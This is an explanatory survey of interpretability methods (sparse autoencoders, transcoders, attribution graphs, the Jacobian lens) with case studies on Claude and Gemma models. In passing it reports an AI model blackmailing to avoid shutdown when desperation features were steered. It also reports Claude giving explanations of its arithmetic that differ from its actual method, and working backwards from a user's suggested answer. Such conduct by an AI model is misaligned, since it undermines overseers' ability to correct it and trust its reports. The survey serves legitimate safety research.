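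Researchers call an SAE's full set of features a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues built theirs in October 2023, around the time Cunningham and colleagues independently published similar work. Bricken's team studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons in its MLP. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

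Someone who examined only the neurons would have missed the Arabic feature. The researchers looked at the 20 passages that most activated each neuron, and only one passage across all the neurons was in Arabic script. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and built a dictionary for it. The typical feature had a fairly close counterpart in the second model, with a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. So the features are not just accidents of one training run, although the two models had the same design and training data.

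A one-layer language model is very weak, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were then using. They chose the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

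Many features responded to the same concept in different languages. The researchers tested the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. This is strong evidence that the feature represents more than the English words for the bridge.

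Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active when a program divided by zero or added a string of text to a number. The researchers learned that "typo" would have been the wrong label only by testing cases that distinguished typos from code errors.

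The features were also mostly distinct from individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

The headline figure of 34 million overstates how many features the researchers found, because about 65% of the features in that dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million. The share of dead features was 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the smallest.

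### Open collections

Outsiders could not repeat the work on Claude because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. Open collections of SAEs have since made such research much easier. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for some layers of a third. The collection has more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*.

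Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights in total. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the documentation for one of these models, lists dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. The target number of features active at once ranges from 10–20 to 60–150, and the documentation recommends 30–60 for most purposes.

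Alibaba's Qwen Team has done the same for seven of its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes these TopK SAEs, which keep 50 or 100 features active and have about 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. Almost all of them have at most a negligible number of dead features, which an extra loss term helps prevent.

Each of these dictionaries is much smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, but together they cover all the layers instead of one. They also let independent researchers look for defects, and those researchers have found several.

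### Features that split

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting can reveal distinctions that researchers hadn't thought to look for. The one-layer model's smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had a single feature for base64, while the dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

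Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, choosing a dictionary size is like choosing a map's scale. But until someone finds that ideal set, a statement such as "the model has one feature for San Francisco" is partly about the dictionary. The same is true of feature counts and of comparisons between two models based on their features.

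### Features that fail to fire

A more serious problem is that a general feature can stay inactive in cases it appears to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. The researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

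The pressure for sparsity causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can represent both the word and its first letter with one active feature instead of two. The same thing happened in the worked example, where the "spiders" feature was inactive on an activation about spider legs.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this cause in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE's version of the first was inactive whenever the second was present. An SAE can therefore rebuild its data perfectly and still give a misleading list of features.

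Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so adding features is unlikely to fix it. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a technique called Matryoshka. It requires small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, which helps keep the general features general. The company says this resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope collection.

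Features in the new collection still miss cases. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one to the other without changing a word, so a feature for a concept should respond equally to both. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, then selected features whose labels described a topic and that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase.

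At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, these features missed 7.3% of cases when the English was reworded, 25.6% in Serbian written in Latin script and 34.6% in Serbian written in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the four versions but not in the Cyrillic one, which a reader couldn't tell from the label.

The comparison with English is somewhat unfair because Karne chose features that were already active on the English and Russian sentences. The comparison between the two alphabets avoids this problem. Karne also points out that a different, more general feature may be active in place of the missing one, in which case the model has not lost the meaning. But someone monitoring only the labelled feature would still miss that meaning, which could be a serious mistake if the feature is labelled "deception".

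### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance that a dictionary included a concept depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

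A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. A search of the feature catalogue would then find no entry for the city. Failing to find a feature for a worrying concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

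Larger dictionaries would help, but they need a lot of computing power. Templeton and colleagues think that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model, unless someone finds far more efficient methods.

### Activity left unexplained

The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from their average. The features left up to 35% unexplained.

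Bricken and colleagues measured how much this remainder affects the model's predictions, which its size doesn't show. They replaced the MLP's activations in their one-layer model with the rebuilt versions and checked how well the model still predicted text. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

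The researchers advise against treating the second figure as nearly complete. They expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point requires more features than the last. What is missing may also include what an investigator is looking for, since a rare and dangerous behaviour would contribute very little to an average over ordinary text.

In some experiments, researchers such as Chanin and colleagues add the leftover part back to the rebuilt activation so that the model's output doesn't change. This is a reasonable way to study one feature in an otherwise normal model, but the output still depends partly on numbers that nobody has interpreted.

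### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar network with a different target. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, it encodes the input of an MLP into sparse features and uses them to rebuild the MLP's output. With the same kind of penalty as before, its loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

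Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder. A feature's encoder weights show which input patterns activate it, and its decoder direction shows what it adds to the output. This lets researchers trace a calculation from one layer's features to the next layer's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses transcoders with 163,840 features for each MLP in Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

A model may spread the work of a single feature over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder allows for this by reading the input of one MLP and helping to predict the outputs of both that MLP and later ones. Researchers train the transcoders for all the layers together. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes some cross-layer transcoders. It also includes skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so that the sparse features need to account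 only for the part of the output that this path doesn't.

A transcoder can match an MLP's output without computing it in the same way, so a path through the transcoder's features is a hypothesis about how the model works. Researchers also dispute how much transcoders offer beyond the neurons they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

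### Responding to a concept and affecting the answer

In a one-layer model, it is fairly easy to connect what a feature responds to with what it does, because no later layers complicate its effect. Bricken and colleagues estimated from the weights which next tokens each feature made more likely. They asked Claude to pick out these tokens using only the feature's label. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

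Later layers of a model may amplify a feature, ignore it or combine it with others, and the passages that activate it are little evidence of which happens. Templeton and colleagues make this point about their code-error feature. Their tests with misspelled variables and division by zero showed only that the feature responds to errors, so they had to change its value to find out whether it affected Sonnet's answers.

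The distinction matters most when a label sounds alarming. When the same researchers asked Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?", the most active features included ones for ghosts and souls, for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, and for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. These features don't necessarily reveal what the model thinks about itself, because Sonnet might use a feature for emotions to write that it has none, or a feature for dangerous AI to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless.

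## Changing features and tracing their effects

Two features can look alike even though only one affects the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a model's middle layers that were active on the same token of the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Both seemed to stand for green, judging by the passages that activated them and the tokens they made more likely. When researchers suppressed one, the answer changed from green to red, but it stayed the same when they suppressed the other.

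The other feature concerned the colour codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the model's answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

Both features were active when the model answered the question about grass, so observation alone could not show which one mattered. In an intervention, researchers change a feature while keeping the prompt and the weights the same, so any difference in the answer must be due to that change. Interventions give much stronger evidence about causes than observation does, but they don't prove that the feature's label is right.

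The usual descriptions of features are a poor substitute for this test. Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the passages that most activated each feature, and improved to 0.355 when also given the tokens and later features that each one affected. Ten groups is a small sample, but the results give little reason to trust descriptions to identify which features cause an answer.

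### Steering, ablation and swapping

Steering adds a feature's direction to an activation to see how behaviour changes. Ablation removes a feature to see what the model can no longer do. Swapping removes one feature and puts another in its place.

Suppose an activation h is (4, 3, 2). A "Texas" feature with direction t = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a value of 5 accounts for the first two numbers. A "California" feature with direction c = (0.6, −0.8, 0) is inactive.

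| Operation | Calculation | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards California with strength 5 | h + 5c | (7, −1, 2) |
| Ablate Texas | h − 5t | (0, 0, 2) |
| Swap Texas for California | h − 5t + 5c | (3, −4, 2) |
| Force Texas to −1 times its value | h − 10t | (−4, −3, 2) |

The third number stays at 2 throughout, so whatever it stores is unaffected. In real models, directions overlap, so changing one feature usually disturbs others a little. When researchers suppress a feature, they usually push it below zero, as in the last row, because removing it often has too little effect.

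Ablation can miss a feature that matters if the model has another route to the same answer. Steering has the opposite weakness, since steering a feature strongly enough may produce behaviour that the feature would never cause in ordinary use. For example, Anthropic steered several features related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made the model blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. This shows that the feature can lead to blackmail, but not that it ever becomes so active without interference.

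A swap is usually the most informative of the three because researchers can predict a particular new answer. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from naming Austin as a capital, but few would make it name Sacramento instead.

### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can't test every possible change in a model with millions of features, so they need a way to choose which ones to try. An attribution graph helps them choose by showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

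The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several layers, to stand in for the model's MLPs. It makes two calculations at each layer:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the values of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the rebuilt MLP output. The matrix E_ℓ holds the encoder weights, and D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions that layer k's features add to the output of layer ℓ. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

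A transcoder's errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, replacing all the MLPs with transcoders left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they studied, the researchers added error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the rebuilt ones. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, at their original values. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but it relies on error terms that nobody can interpret.

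With attention fixed, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the value of the source feature and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to the target. If "Texas" has a value of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature's input. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

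Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They work out how much each feature contributes to the output along every path. Suppose that the output "Austin" gets 40% of its input directly from "Texas" and 60% from the feature that promotes "Austin", which itself gets half of its input from "Texas". The total share for "Texas" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the matrix S holds the direct shares, a single formula adds up the paths of every length:

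S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the features and other nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of connections 500-fold.

The researchers then group features by hand. One feature in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas. Others respond to different Texan subjects, but they all play the same role on this prompt, so the researchers treat them as a single "Texas" group. This makes the graph readable, but it requires some subjective judgment.

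The replacement model may not work the same way as Claude, so the researchers then changed the feature groups in Claude itself and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. They chose the groups and labels before measuring these effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to match the results.

Suppressing one feature nearly always affects the next one as predicted, because the graph's direct connections come from the model's own weights and fixed attention. Effects further along, particularly on the output, are a better test. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' predicted influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

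Outside researchers can use the method too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version, and Neuronpedia reports that several groups have since re-implemented the method. The public library supports small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with a probability of 98%. It may have reached this answer by first identifying Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

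The attribution graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas features and the features that promote capitals raise the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the features that promote "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became inactive and Claude named other state capitals, such as Albany and Sacramento. The features that promote capitals in general were largely unaffected, as expected from the graph.

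The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for other places. They took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and the rest from similar prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki. They set the Texas features to −2 times their value and added the new ones at several times their usual strength.

| Features in place of Texas | Strength | Claude's top answer | Probability |
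|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are strong evidence that Claude uses the intermediate step. The prompt still mentions Dallas and a state, so Claude would be unlikely to answer "Constantinople" unless the later layers looked up the capital of whatever place the features represented. The features for places that aren't American states had to be much stronger, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into a calculation about states.

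### A rhyme before the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for the word "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between, raising the probability of "like", which sets up a comparison that can end in a noun.

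When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". They also tried replacing both endings with "green", using a feature from another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

To test whether the result held beyond one couplet, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. It usually rewrote the whole line to fit that word, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after a first line about moonlight. This is good evidence that the features can guide a whole line towards an ending.

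The researchers found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied, so it is less clear how often Claude chooses its rhymes in advance. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may have chosen the rhyme later.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. In a simplified version of the graph, one path uses the approximate size of the numbers to estimate the sum as near 92. Another uses only their last digits. In this path, a feature for the pair 6 and 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

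The feature for the pair is an entry in a memorised addition table. Claude needs such intermediate features because no single feature can detect a particular sum in one step. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so its score for the numbers x and y is u(x) + v(y) plus a constant. The scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain u(1), u(2), v(3) and v(4). A feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

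Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the approximate path stayed mostly intact and Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9, Claude answered 91, while the same reasoning would predict 92. Researchers can therefore control the paths separately, but this simple account of them doesn't predict every result.

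Claude also uses the addition table outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when Claude had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how it got 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so being in a conversation had not made Claude switch to the school method.

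Claude described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used. This is probably because it learned to explain addition from text by people, who usually describe carrying, but learned to add by whatever method gave correct sums in training.

This example shows that even a fluent and mathematically correct explanation is weak evidence about the method a model used. A single example can't show that models' descriptions of themselves are always wrong, and the experiments with planted concepts suggest that some do depend on internal states.

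Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine internally, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and confirmed the 4. The graph shows that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested 1, 2 or 3 instead, Claude's reasoning ended at that number each time. On a similar question that used the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it rejected the wrong suggestions.

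Changing the suggested answer would have shown that Claude depended on it, even without access to the model's internals. The graph also shows that Claude used the suggestion by working backwards from it to a step that would lead to that answer.

### Prompts that tracing doesn't explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they show what the method can find but not how often it succeeds.

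Attention is a common cause of failure. A graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why attention selected it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the important step, where attention selected that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt".

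Error terms can also hide most of a calculation. The same researchers studied Claude's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably works poorly on text so unlike its training data.

Features may also be too narrow to support a general explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. An explanation based on the features from one prompt may therefore not apply to another, even when the output is the same.

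The replacement can also make a calculation look shorter than it is. The researchers gave the 18-layer model a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. Single-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the model builds up the concept over several layers, the graph misrepresents how it does so.

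These gaps matter most for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss some dangerous calculations, so failing to find one is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Later work has begun to fill the gap in explaining attention. Each attention layer has several parts called heads. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with keys from that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that key's position. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain these matches by measuring how pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, strengthen or weaken them. They also add this information to attribution graphs. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced circuit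 tracing with attention on Neuronpedia (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) reported a study of attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and Claude answered all of them correctly. When they began each prompt with a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

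Claude usually still had the information about which option was correct, though its answers alone might suggest that the statement had confused it about the facts. The researchers checked this using a feature that normally marks the correct option. In about 93% of cases, the feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.

The heads that normally bring the correct option forward often attended to the wrong option, so the interference came before the late layers. If Claude had selected the correct option and then reversed its choice in a late layer, these heads would still have attended to the correct one.

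The researchers traced this interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when Claude detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. On the query side of these heads, it combined with harm-detecting features on the key side to reduce attention. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. The researchers got the same result when they changed the feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads, which is good evidence that it acts through attention.

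The score of 48.1% also fits this explanation. Interference that makes attention to the two options roughly equal would produce a score closer to chance. If Claude had reliably identified the correct option and deliberately given the other one, it would have scored close to zero.

The account is incomplete. Suppressing harm detection on the correct option did not consistently restore the answers, as it also should have if harm detection there were the whole cause. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option, however, raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that harm detection is spread over many features and layers. They also found that parts of the activations that their features did not capture interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary.

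### Interventions outside the normal range

Researchers routinely force the features in these experiments below zero, although they are never negative in normal use. In the rhyme case, they suppressed some features to −10 or −15 times their usual level and added others at up to 15 times their usual level. Ordinary prompts don't put a model in such a state, so its behaviour there may not reflect how it normally works.

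Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large changes because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. For example, if the transcoder divides a concept among many features and the researchers find only half of them, they have to change those more to make up for the rest. This is plausible, but it means the size of an effect is a poor measure of how important a feature normally is. The researchers also usually tried the change at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look stronger than a change at a fixed layer would.

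The direction of an effect is more trustworthy, especially if the researchers predicted the specific new answer. Random disturbance could easily make Claude stop saying "Austin", but it is much less likely to produce the right capital for each of five different places.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the 18-layer research model and its replacement respond to the same small change. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but they diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

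### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains a model's response to a single prompt. To explain the model's behaviour in general, researchers would need to interpret the connections between features that apply to every prompt, but many of these connections are misleading. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

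Superposition causes the problem, because two features whose directions overlap can have a strong connection that has no effect on the model's behaviour or makes its predictions worse. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified such weights in a trained model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices to get a separate weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all.

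The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Training didn't remove it, presumably because adjusting one connection disturbs others that share the same dimensions.

Turner and colleagues judged each weight by two measures. Its helpfulness is the amount by which the model's average prediction error rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

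effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here, a is the list of amounts the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Var_p(a) is the variance of these amounts, weighted by the tokens' probabilities p. A weight that adds 0.2 to the score of a token with a probability of 50% has an effectiveness of 0.005. A weight ten times as strong that acts on a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of only about 0.0002. A connection as strong as the one from "IN" to "utions" can therefore have almost no effect.

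The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, compared with a total error of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

Even after that, a single-layer model has about 50 million weights left, far too many for anyone to read. A better way of picking out interference weights wouldn't help much, because nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that the features themselves are the problem, and that researchers need to divide the model into different units before its weights become simple enough to read.

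## Translating internal states into words

Features from a sparse autoencoder need labels, which may be wrong. Two methods from 2026 produce words directly from an activation. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists single words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, using a fixed calculation that takes little compute. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates several short paragraphs about the activation. These can express much more than a list of single words, but they also contain made-up details.

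### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The J-lens improves on an older method, the logit lens, which takes the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, W_U, and applies it at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

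The logit lens works well near the end of a model but poorly in earlier layers, because it assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer. When *J-Space* applied it to Gemma on the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the earlier layers gave words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" appeared only after layer 26, whereas the J-lens had shown "spiders" at layer 21.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It first estimates how a small change in an activation would change the final residual stream. A matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, describes this effect: each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream per unit of change in one number of the activation. The J-lens uses an average of many Jacobians:

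J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The activation is at position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one, so the lens also picks up words the model may output later. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The researchers averaged the Jacobian across 1,000 samples of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a general tendency to say a word with how the model is using the concept in that prompt. On the spider prompt, for instance, strengthening "spider" should raise the score of "8". In most other texts, "spider" is unrelated to "8", but strengthening it still makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. Averaging keeps this general effect, while effects specific to one prompt mostly cancel out. In their tests, ten samples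 worked almost as well as 1,000.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's eventual output. It predicts the output better than the J-lens, but this makes it worse at showing the steps in between. Claude answered one question with "red" after working out that the planet was Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" almost throughout.

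### The J-space and how to swap words in it

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space is a set of possible activations, not a separate part of the network. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to the activation, and the remainder is outside the J-space.

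To swap two words, the researchers work out how much of each word's direction an activation contains and exchange the amounts. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (4.6, 0.8, 2) contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", plus 2 in the third dimension. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant", which gives (3.4, 3.2, 2). The information in the third dimension is unchanged.

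In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in a single word. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". Similar swaps worked across 14 categories, including countries and animals.

This result is not very surprising, because the J-lens consists of directions that affect what the model says. In a more informative follow-up, the researchers built a second representation of each concept without the J-lens. They recorded Claude's activations when someone asked it to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6–7% of the variance of these representations was in the J-space. Yet swapping that small part put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same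 strength did so in only 5%.

### Silent reasoning

Claude can also hold words in the J-space while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told it to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. When Claude was partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of the word Claude was copying. When Claude wasn't told to do the calculation, the numbers almost never appeared.

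Claude can only partly control these contents. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

To test whether Claude uses such intermediate results, the researchers wrote 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider and swapped the unspoken intermediate concept for a random alternative of the same kind. Claude's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

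Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping answers, such as "8", which is good evidence that Claude computes the concept first and then uses it. If the concept swap changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" overlapped with the direction for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

Claude can also use the same word to answer several kinds of question. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with, particularly number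 words.

### Tasks that don't need the J-space

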